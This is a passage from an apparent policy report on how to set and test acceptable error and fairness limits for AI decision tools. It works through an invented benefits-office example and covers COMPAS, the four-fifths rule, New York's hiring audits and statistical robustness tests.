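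They propose favouring caution by adopting the ALARP test of gross disproportion, and giving regulators and affected people a say. This still doesn't produce a number, and two honest providers could disagree about whether £53 is too much. But a regulator who sees the calculation can challenge the estimate that caseworkers would catch 300 wrong flags. The regulator has much less to challenge if the provider says only that it followed industry practice.

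### Combining probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Gasiola and colleagues show that each part of this definition can be interpreted in several ways.

The probability that a tool will make an error depends on how many decisions are counted. Suppose a benefits tool loses applications at random, on average one in every 10,000 decisions. The probability of losing at least one application is 0.01% for a single decision, about 63% over a year of 10,000 decisions, and above 99% over five such years.

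If the office checks 100 old cases and finds none in which a wrong flag led to someone losing their home, a cautious estimate of the probability is the upper end of a 95% confidence range, about 3%, rather than zero. After 3,000 cases without such a loss, the estimate falls to about 0.1%. Requiring the office to report the upper figure gives it a reason to check more cases, which it would not have if it could report zero.

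Severity is harder to judge, because many harms to rights leave no visible trace and people experience the same loss differently. Money is a convenient measure of lost property but doesn't suit lost freedom of expression. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, as courts in effect do when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. But a ranking that places eviction above a late payment doesn't show how many times worse eviction is, and some ways of combining severity with probability need that figure.

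The most familiar measure is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. A severity-first approach first sets aside systems whose worst harm is mild, then considers how probable the harms from the remaining systems are. The invented figures below describe three tools that a benefits office might use.

| Tool | Harm to a claimant | Probability per application | Severity (0 to 100) | Expected risk |
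|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Needless request for a payslip | 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| B | Payments wrongly stopped for a month | 2% | 40 | 0.8 |
| C | Benefit wrongly ended and home lost | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |

Tool A has the highest expected risk and C the lowest. A regulator who scrutinised every tool with an expected risk above 0.5 would examine A and B but not C. Ranking the tools by severity reverses the order. A regulator who first set aside every tool with a severity below 30 would examine B and C but not A. One who first set aside every tool with a probability of harm below 1% would exclude C without considering how severe the harm was.

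A defender of expected risk could reply that the problem is the severity scores rather than the method. In 10,000 applications, tool A sends 2,000 needless requests and tool C causes ten people to lose their homes. Losing a home is scored as only 20 times as bad as receiving a needless request. If it were scored as more than 200 times as bad, C would have a higher expected risk than A. A scale that stops at 100 can hide this kind of disagreement, because it limits how much worse the worst harm can be scored.

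Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach, combined with weighing a system's expected risk against the benefits of its purpose, and the reduction in risk from regulation against the cost of regulating. As evidence, they cite the Act's ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which has exceptions but doesn't depend on how probable the harm is. This reading is plausible, but the ban doesn't prove it, since legislators may also have thought the harm likely.

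### Risk hacking

The choice of method matters more when the person choosing benefits from a low score. A provider could avoid regulation by picking definitions and measurements that make its system look less risky, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The provider of the tool that loses applications could report the 0.01% and leave out the 63%. It could also collect little data and report that it had observed no harm.

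A provider could also get around a risk limit by dividing one risk into several. Koessler and colleagues explain that American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. The provider of a benefits tool could list misread payslips, mistaken identities and lost documents as separate hazards and apply the full limit to each. Article 9(5) guards against this by requiring the overall risk to be judged, provided someone adds the hazards up.

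Article 6(3) of the AI Act gives providers an early opportunity for risk hacking, because it lets them take a system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. This exemption doesn't apply to a benefits tool that scores people, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk. However, the tool's provider would still decide how to measure the residual risk.

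Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would put the 0.01% and the 63% side by side. That makes selective reporting harder but leaves open which figure should decide the matter. A regulator could settle that before the provider knows which method favours its system.

### Whether rights can be counted

Some legal scholars object to measuring these harms at all. They see a fundamental right as a boundary that public bodies may not cross, so they think it makes no sense to calculate how far a tool may infringe it. A claimant entitled to a benefit is no less entitled to it because the tool found 700 real errors in other people's applications. If the office simply adds up gains and losses, small savings for enough taxpayers could outweigh the loss of her home.

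Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already measure interference with rights. Judges have to consider how serious a restriction on a right is when they decide whether it is proportionate. Courts also award money for violations, as when an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. This example is weaker than it looks, because the €400 compensated the person for a wrong and didn't entitle the Commission to transfer someone else's data for the same price.

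A limit without a number still permits some rate of harm. If the law requires the benefits office to take "appropriate" care and the office wrongly flags 900 honest people, the law has in effect allowed a rate of 10% unless somebody intervenes. In safety regulation, some regulators start from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE observes that in practice this often becomes a maximum level of risk that nobody may exceed. Only a ban on the activity, or a design that makes the harm impossible, reduces the permitted rate to zero.

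Writing down a numerical limit can change how people behave. Managers who know that the limit is 10% may stop trying to improve the tool once it reaches 9%. Everyone involved in criminal courts knows that some innocent people are convicted, yet no legal system publishes a quota of wrongful convictions. An innocent prisoner can have her conviction overturned no matter how few other people are wrongly convicted.

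Both sides can be partly right, because an error limit and an individual right serve different purposes. The limit determines whether the office may keep using the tool, but the office should still owe a correction to anyone the tool gets wrong, even if the tool is well within its limit. Some rules don't need an error rate. For example, the office can't guarantee that it will never misjudge an application, but it can keep claimants' nationality out of the tool altogether.

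### Limited, justified and open to revision

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions for accepting residual risk instead of setting an acceptable level. It concerns robots that keep learning once in use, so their designers can't foresee everything the robots will do. Van Lier and colleagues argue that no method will make such robots always act in line with human values. They consider the remaining risk acceptable only if it is limited and justified, and if people can revise that judgement.

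A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the harm. Besides probability and severity, the assessment covers how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small harms accumulate.

Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. Van Lier and colleagues draw here on Taebi (2017), who distinguishes between a technology that people accept and one that is ethically acceptable. People may go along with a technology because they lack information or have no alternative, so their existing behaviour is not a reliable guide to how much risk is acceptable.

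The last condition accounts for unexpected changes. For example, a playground may pass every safety check, but as summers get hotter, its equipment may become hot enough to burn children.

Van Lier and colleagues leave open whether their framework works for systems without a body, such as those based on language models. The three conditions seem to transfer well, because none of them depends on a body or on continued learning. For the benefits tool, a cap on what a flag can trigger would limit the harm. To justify the remaining risk, the office would have to explain why honest claimants should bear it, and whether some groups bear more than others. The office would also need to revise its judgement if fewer applications contained errors, because a larger share of the flags would then be wrong.

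Much of the detailed framework transfers less well. One part is about matching a robot's appearance to its abilities, so that a robot with eyes can see. Under another, organisations such as museums and hospitals try out robots before anyone takes one home. A benefits office could introduce its tool in stages too, starting with a few hundred applications and stopping if too many flags were wrong. But claimants who need the money can't easily leave the trial the way a museum visitor can walk away from a robot.

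The conditions also don't determine how low the limit should be. An office could meet all three and still have to choose between allowing 5% and 10% wrong flags.

### Thresholds for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have to make a similar choice about much larger harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, such as when a model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

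Risk thresholds address what people care about, but risk estimates are unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from and much depends on what criminals and governments do. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much additional risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would create more risk than that without safeguards, and test its models for those capabilities. For now, they say, risk estimates should inform such decisions but not determine them.

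This reason for relying on capabilities is much weaker for a benefits tool. The office makes 10,000 similar decisions a year and can investigate a sample to learn how often the tool is wrong, so it has less excuse for not setting a limit on the harm itself.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but developers seemed to have no clear limits on the probability and severity of harm. Developers still use capability thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Companies can also revise what they plan to do when their safeguards fall short. Semafor's *Anthropic eases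 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should define their own levels of risk in advance and explain how these determine whether a risk is acceptable. The levels must refer to a model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. The code singles out large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. A caseworker's use of a chatbot for advice on whether to refuse a claim falls far outside these risks, so the benefits office would have to set its own limit on how often the chatbot may be wrong.

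## Setting limits on errors and on differences between groups

A higher cut-off score means fewer wrong flags but more missed cases, so the benefits office has to decide how bad one error is compared with the other before it sets a limit on either.

### From the costs of error to a cut-off

Suppose the tool gives an application a probability *p* of needing investigation. If the office investigates, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the application was sound, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the office leaves the application alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Assume that correct outcomes cost nothing. Investigating is then at least as good as doing nothing when

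(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case is four times as bad as a wrongful investigation, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%; if the reverse is true, it is 80%. Only the ratio matters, so the office doesn't have to measure how bad either error is on its own.

With a cut-off of 20%, four in five people right at the cut-off have done nothing wrong. An official who finds that intolerable doesn't really believe a missed case is four times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

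The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. If only one in ten of the applications scored at 20% needs investigation, the office will investigate nine honest people at the cut-off for each case it finds, when it expects to investigate four. The assumption about correct outcomes is also too simple, because an investigator's time costs money whatever she finds. If the staff time for each investigation counts half as much as the harm done by a wrongful one, the cut-off rises from 20% to 30%, or (1 + 0.5) ÷ 5.

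### Who sets the ratio

The acceptable ratio of wrongful investigations to missed overpayments is a value judgement about whose losses matter more, so data on past applications can't determine it. Taxpayers bear most of the cost of missed overpayments, while wrongful investigations harm claimants. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* calls on public authorities to make their analysis of errors understandable to citizens.

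People often set the relative weight of false positives and false negatives without noticing. A developer who leaves the software at its default cut-off of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad. So does one who picks the most accurate model, because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally.

A manager can set the relative weight of missed cases and wrongful investigations through the budget. Suppose the office has enough investigators for 1,600 cases, and the 1,600th application on the tool's list has a 15% chance of needing investigation. By investigating it, the office acts as if a missed case were at least 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful investigation (85 ÷ 15). If the budget then falls to 1,000 investigations, and the 1,000th application has a one in three chance, the implied ratio falls to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about what claimants should have to put up with.

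The office can't work out this ratio from the overall share of flags that are correct. That share is 44% for the invented tool, but it includes near-certain cases at the top of the list, which the office would investigate under almost any ratio.

To get a ratio, the office could ask officials how many honest people they would be willing to investigate to find one more case. An answer of four gives the 20% cut-off. People may find such an abstract question hard, so showing them the results of different cut-offs would help. The figures below are invented.

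| Cut-off | Investigations | Cases found | Honest people investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| Current | 1,600 | 700 | 900 |
| Lower | 2,600 | 800 | 1,800 |

Moving from the higher cut-off to the current one finds 200 more cases and puts 600 more honest people under investigation, or three for each extra case. Moving from the current cut-off to the lower one puts nine more honest people under investigation for each extra case. Someone who prefers the current cut-off to both alternatives therefore thinks a missed case is between three and nine times as bad as a wrongful investigation. Adding more rows would narrow the range.

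The office should also ask claimants to make the same choices, because non-claimants in the surveys by Dong and colleagues misjudged what claimants wanted. It should tell everyone what happens after a flag. If officials settle on nine and claimants on three, averaging the answers to six doesn't make the result fair. Publishing both answers would at least oblige whoever makes the final choice to explain it.

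### Measures of fairness between groups

A single cut-off can still produce very different error rates for different groups. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) lists five rates that researchers commonly compare between groups. The last column gives each rate for all the applicants to the benefits office.

| Measure | What it shows in the benefits office | Invented tool |
|---|---|---|
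| Selection rate | Share of all applications flagged | 16% |
| True positive rate | Share of cases needing investigation that the tool flags | 70% |
| False positive rate | Share of sound applications that the tool flags | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flags that are right | 44% |
| False omission rate | Share of unflagged applications that needed investigation | 3.6% |

A tool is fair by one of these measures if the rate is the same in every group. Which measure seems most important depends partly on a person's position. An honest claimant wants to know the false positive rate, which is how likely the tool is to flag honest claimants, while an investigator reviewing a flagged file wants to know how likely the flag is to be right.

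All five rates treat a decision as having the same effect on everyone who receives it. Wilms and Heitz point out that this is often wrong, as with a medical treatment that helps patients who have the disease but causes severe side effects in those who don't. They therefore also consider measures that assign a separate benefit or harm to each combination of decision and true condition.

### Why the measures conflict

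Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications. In group A, 20% need investigation, and in group B, 10% do. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the applications that need investigation, and half of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need investigation | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 60 |
| Sound applications | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

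The tool catches the same share of cases in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet it wrongly flags honest people in group A more than twice as often as in the other group. A larger share of group A needs investigation, so the tool makes more correct flags there. If half the flags in each group are wrong, group A also gets more wrong flags, and these are spread over fewer honest people.

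This follows from an identity that holds for any tool that makes at least one correct flag. If *b* is the base rate in a group,

false positive rate = true positive rate × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*).

The first two terms on the right are 0.6 and 1 for both groups. The last term is 0.25 for group A and 0.11 for group B, so the false positive rates have to differ. To lower group A's false positive rate to 6.7% while keeping half of its flags right, the office could catch only 27% of group A's true cases.

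Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published a version of this identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, who also led the New York bail study, proved a related result with Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It applies to the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

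- a score of 30% means a 30% chance in either group
- people who have the feature get the same average score in both groups
- people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the scores predict perfectly. A better model can narrow the differences, but no realistic one will remove them.

The proof takes the base rates as given, although an office may have measured them badly. If investigators checked group A more often in the past, the records will show more errors for group A even if both groups make errors equally often. The office would then be choosing between fairness measures when it should be correcting its data.

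### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. These are the results for Black and white defendants.

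| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffenders rated medium or high risk | 72% | 52% |
| Non-reoffenders rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Medium or high ratings that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the COMPAS score biased because, as it accurately reported, Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied, also accurately, that a medium or high rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

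Differences in base rates don't account for the whole gap, because COMPAS also gave a medium or high rating to a larger share of Black reoffenders. But if it had given those ratings to only 52% of Black reoffenders, and the same share of the ratings had proved correct, it would still have given them to about 33% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend. Like other crime records, the figures also depend partly on where the police patrol.

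There is a strong case for putting ProPublica's measure first in decisions about jail, because it concerns people who would lose their liberty for no reason. Northpointe's measure lets a judge check whether a rating means the same for everyone, which is also a sensible requirement. A court that wanted to limit group differences would have to decide which measure to put first, and it couldn't settle that from the data or the proofs.

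### The four-fifths rule

One widely used limit is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. An employer divides the rate at which it selects each group by the highest rate of any group, and the process fails if a ratio is below 0.8. For example, if it hires 30% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the process fails because the ratio is 0.75.

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to California guidance from 1972 but find no official reason for the figure. According to an anecdotal account they quote, the 80% figure was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters wanted to use a statistical test, but the staff enforcing the guidance couldn't run one. Aviation's figure of one in a billion was also rough at first, but it was based on an accident rate.

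Federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to find the serious ones. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test failed the rule had to validate it by showing that it measured something relevant to the job. Validation was expensive, so employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio above 0.8.

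Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the ratio has never been a legal definition of discrimination. It is used in disparate impact law, which concerns practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on one group. Someone who sues over such a practice must first show the difference, usually with statistics. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if this defence succeeds, the person suing can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. Courts have ruled against employers with ratios above 0.8 and for employers with ratios below 0.8.

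Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem of small samples with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, so the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67 at both. One firm hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hired 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed for discriminating against men.

Chance has a large effect at these sizes. Suppose an employer gives every applicant the same 30% chance of selection. With ten men and ten women, it will fail the rule in one direction or the other about three times in four. With 100 of each, it will fail about three times in ten, and with 1,000 of each, about once in a thousand. Even the larger firm's result isn't strong evidence, because by a standard chi-squared test, a gap at least that wide would occur about 10% of the time if the true rates were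 equal.

A large employer can have the opposite problem. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, it passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though chance couldn't plausibly explain a shortfall of 900 women. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical critique, found that the rule could often produce large errors of both kinds.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group, while a larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers. Watkins and Chen criticize software developers for dropping these qualifications when they built the ratio into fairness toolkits and labelled it "disparate impact", as if it stood for the whole area of law.

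The rule works poorly for the benefits office because the result depends on which outcome the office counts. The tool in the two-group example flags 24% of group A and 12% of group B. If the office compares the shares not flagged, 76% and 88%, the ratio is 0.86 and the tool passes. If it compares the flag rates, the ratio is 0.5 and the tool fails. Neither ratio shows how many of the flagged people were honest.

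### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an audit that includes the ratio. The law covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool in advance.

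The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the calculation is the same as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

But the city sets no ratio that a tool must reach. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws. A reader who knows the four-fifths rule may compare the published figure with 0.8, the only pass mark available. The audit also doesn't have to show whether the tool rejected good candidates.

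Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool qualifies.

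### The rule after the federal policy changes

The federal government has been withdrawing support for disparate-impact law since April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to stop using it. Paretti (2025), in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, reports that an internal memo instructed EEOC staff to close, by the end of September 2025, almost all complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The people who had complained could still go to court.

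In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was illegal. The Office argues that unequal results should matter only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that employers may presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job.

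The worry is justified when an employer adjusts a model until the ratio reaches 0.8, and Raghavan and Kim also criticise using the ratio as a design target. It is less convincing when an employer could drop a useless requirement. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate-impact liability, the company required a high school diploma or a passed intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

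Federal agencies are withdrawing the Guidelines one by one. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its civil service rules in July 2026, and the Labor Department rescinded its version effective 26 October. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Private employers' existing obligations generally continue until the rule takes effect.

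Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the official source of the four-fifths figure, but Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the Civil Rights Act itself in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and courts may continue to find the Guidelines' principles on validating tests persuasive. Some states are adding protections instead. New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact rules that address automated hiring tools, and Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

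A separate EEOC proposal could matter more for measurement because it would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep data that allow analysis of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such data, nobody can calculate the four-fifths ratio or any other group measure. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that the government still requests employers' data, now to look for intentional discrimination.

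### Choosing among trade-offs

An office that has picked a fairness measure still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. Wilms and Heitz looked for the best available compromises, known as the Pareto frontier. A decision rule is on the frontier if no other rule could improve either fairness or how well the decision-maker's goals are met without worsening the other.

They proved that, for yes-or-no decisions and a wide range of fairness measures, the rules on the frontier apply a separate cut-off to each group's probabilities. The frontier's position depends on the population, the value of each outcome and the chosen measure of fairness, not on how the developer builds the model. The invented figures below show what separate cut-offs could do in the two-group example.

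| Cut-off for group A | Cases found in both groups | Honest people flagged in both groups | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for B | 180 | 180 | 15% | 6.7% |
| Higher | 160 | 140 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Higher still | 140 | 113 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Closing the gap completely means missing 40 more cases, but it spares 67 honest people in group A. The frontier shows this trade-off but not whether it is worth making. It can also reveal room for improvement, because a tool that falls short of the frontier could in principle become fairer without missing more cases. That is useful in an American lawsuit that depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

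Wilms and Heitz show that, for some fairness measures, rules on the frontier can prefer people with a lower chance of success. For example, a lender that had to achieve equal repayment rates in two groups might reject the safest applicants in one group to lower that group's repayment rate. Those applicants would hardly consider the system fair, which is a reason to question the measure.

Separate cut-offs may also be illegal. Since 1991, American law has banned employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Leaving group membership out of the data may not prevent this, since a model in one of Wilms and Heitz's examples still learned to apply group-specific cut-offs. Developers can instead change the training data, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted the cases used to train its welfare model. The proof also depends on accurate probabilities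 for each group, which an office with poor records won't have.

A limit on the gap alone would be a mistake, because the office could meet it by lowering group B's cut-off until the tool wrongly flagged 15% of honest people in that group too. That would put another 75 people under needless investigation and help nobody in group A. A ceiling applied to each group separately would prevent this.

### A model written limit

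The benefits office could write its limit as follows. The numbers are examples, and someone with the authority to choose them would have to defend them.

> An application is sound if it has no error that affects the amount due. An investigation is wrongful if the office opens it on a sound application because the tool flagged it. In any six-month period, the office may wrongfully investigate no more than 10% of the sound applications in each of these groups: applicants under 30, applicants aged 30 or over, women, men, citizens and non-citizens. Over the same period, the office must find at least 65% of all applications that need investigation. If the office exceeds the 10% ceiling for any group, its director must announce this publicly within five working days. From then on, no investigation may begin until a caseworker has read the file and agreed with the flag. If the office exceeds the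 ceiling again in the next period, it must stop using the tool.

Because the office must find 65% of cases, it can't meet the ceiling by flagging almost nobody. The office would need to record citizenship to check the limit, but it should keep that information out of the tool. If the cut-off formula gives a score that would break the ceiling, the office has to use a higher cut-off. It would also have to estimate the rates from a sample that includes unflagged applications, with enough people in each group to avoid the errors that the four-fifths rule produces in small samples.

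The hypothetical tool finds 70% of cases and would pass if the ceiling on wrong flags applied only to the overall rate. But its rate of wrong flags for applicants under 30 is 15%, so the director would have to order caseworkers to read every flagged file. If caseworkers caught a third of the wrong flags, the rate for younger applicants would fall to exactly 10%. The office would still find enough cases if caseworkers wrongly dismissed up to 50 correct flags.

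## Testing whether a system stays within its limits

To apply a written limit, the benefits office has to estimate its tool's error rate from a sample of applications.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a supplier says its tool is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. The office draws cases at random, establishes the right answer for each and finds no mistakes. If the tool's true error rate is *p*, its chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The office needs enough cases that a tool with a 1% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting them all right:

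0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

For a limit of 1%, the tool must get 299 cases right without a mistake. For a limit of 0.1%, it must get 2,995 right. Dividing three by the limit gives roughly the same numbers. These tests give 95% confidence, which means that a tool that exceeds the limit would pass by luck at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a tool that passes has a 95% chance of being within the limit.

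The calculation assumes that:

- the office draws the cases at random from all those the limit covers, and not, say, from a single branch
- one mistake doesn't make another more likely, as it would if many of the files came from the same employer
- someone can establish the right answer in every case
- the tool doesn't change afterwards
- the office fixes the sample size in advance and counts every test.

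The last assumption is easy to abuse. A supplier whose tool is wrong 1% of the time could test it on five fresh samples and have a 22% chance of getting at least one clean result to advertise.

A good tool can also fail the test. A tool with an error rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 cases. The office could allow one mistake, but it would then need 473 cases to support the same claim.

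The required sample grows quickly when each group has to pass separately. With six groups that don't overlap, the office needs 1,794 cases for a 1% limit. For a 0.1% limit it needs 17,970, which is more applications than it receives. If one group makes up 5% of applicants, a simple random sample would need about 5,980 people to include 299 from that group, so sampling each group separately takes fewer cases.

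A tool with an error rate of 0.1% in every group would pass all six of the 299-case tests only 17% of the time. If the office instead announces a result for each group, a tool with a true error rate of 1% in all six has a 26% chance of passing in at least one group by luck. Testing 477 people in each group brings that chance below 5%.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage test

Levy and Perl's proposal has two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the permitted failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes, ε, that the system must cope with. In their braking example, ε might cover glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, and the authority would divide δ among them according to how often each occurs.

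In the second stage, a statistical test puts an upper bound on the failure rate. The tester needs the system's outputs but not its code or internal weights. The test uses two tools, RoMA for a single input and gRoMA for a category of inputs.

1. The tester draws examples that the system already classifies correctly, such as photographs in which it detects a pedestrian.
2. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of each example, all within ε.
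3. For each copy, it records the highest confidence score the system gives to any wrong answer.
4. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them mathematically and checks again. If they still don't, it gives no result.
5. It uses the bell curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold.
6. gRoMA averages the results for all the examples and adds a margin for sampling error.

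In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) give an example using 10,000 altered copies of one image. Each copy's highest wrong score was recorded, and these scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so about 96% of these scores should fall below it.

The bell curve lets the tester estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. But a one-in-a-billion failure corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average, and a thousand copies would rarely include a score much more than three above it, so the tester has to assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

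The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For results between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of *n* examples understates the true failure rate by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*nt*²). Levy and Perl acknowledge that this bound is conservative. Its standard form requires about 15,000 examples without any failures to support a 1% limit with 95% confidence, compared with 299 in the simpler test. They also say a developer can use it to calculate the sample needed to support their braking limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence. That sample would be about 2.3 billion billion examples. They give no measured results for braking, and it is hard to see how anyone could obtain them this way.

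The published experiments have much looser margins. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) tested an image classifier on 100 pictures from each of ten categories. The classifier's stability scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, but the margin was five percentage points.

### How accurate the test is

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact method on six small artificial networks. RoMA's estimates were off by 0.06 to 1.00 percentage points. It estimated one network's failure rate at 9.64% when the true rate was 10.60%, so anyone applying a 10% limit to the estimate alone would have wrongly passed that network. The exact method hadn't finished after 24 hours on five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, so the accuracy of RoMA's results on them is unknown. Natan Levy is an author of the proposal and of all three papers on the tools, and independent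 researchers have not yet confirmed these results on a system in use.

The scores often don't follow a bell curve. In the 2021 experiments, fewer than 13% of images had scores that followed one before rescaling. After rescaling, RoMA gave a result for 82% of the images in one experiment and 90% in another. If the classifier behaves most erratically on the images without a result, the average for the rest will look too good.

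Language systems are even harder to test. In the 2025 study, two versions of a small language model labelled sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with near-synonyms, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the bell-curve check even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 points of the exact figures, but they have no formal guarantee when the scores don't follow a bell curve.

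Levy and Perl suggest two responses to a failed check. The tester can try every possible input, which is rarely practical, or narrow ε until the scores pass. Narrowing ε could leave the most troublesome inputs uncertified, although the certificate would have to identify them.

Even an exact result would show only that the system's answers are stable when the input changes slightly. gRoMA starts with examples that the classifier gets right, so it doesn't count the 6.3% of ordinary test images that the classifier got wrong. A benefits tool that flagged every non-citizen would look perfectly stable if the tester changed the rent by £1 or the date of birth by a day. Levy and Perl say that their framework doesn't address fairness. The benefits office could adopt their rule that an authority must publish the limit before anyone runs the test, but it would have to investigate people's applications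 to measure how often the tool flags people wrongly.

### An audit of a Spanish employment agency

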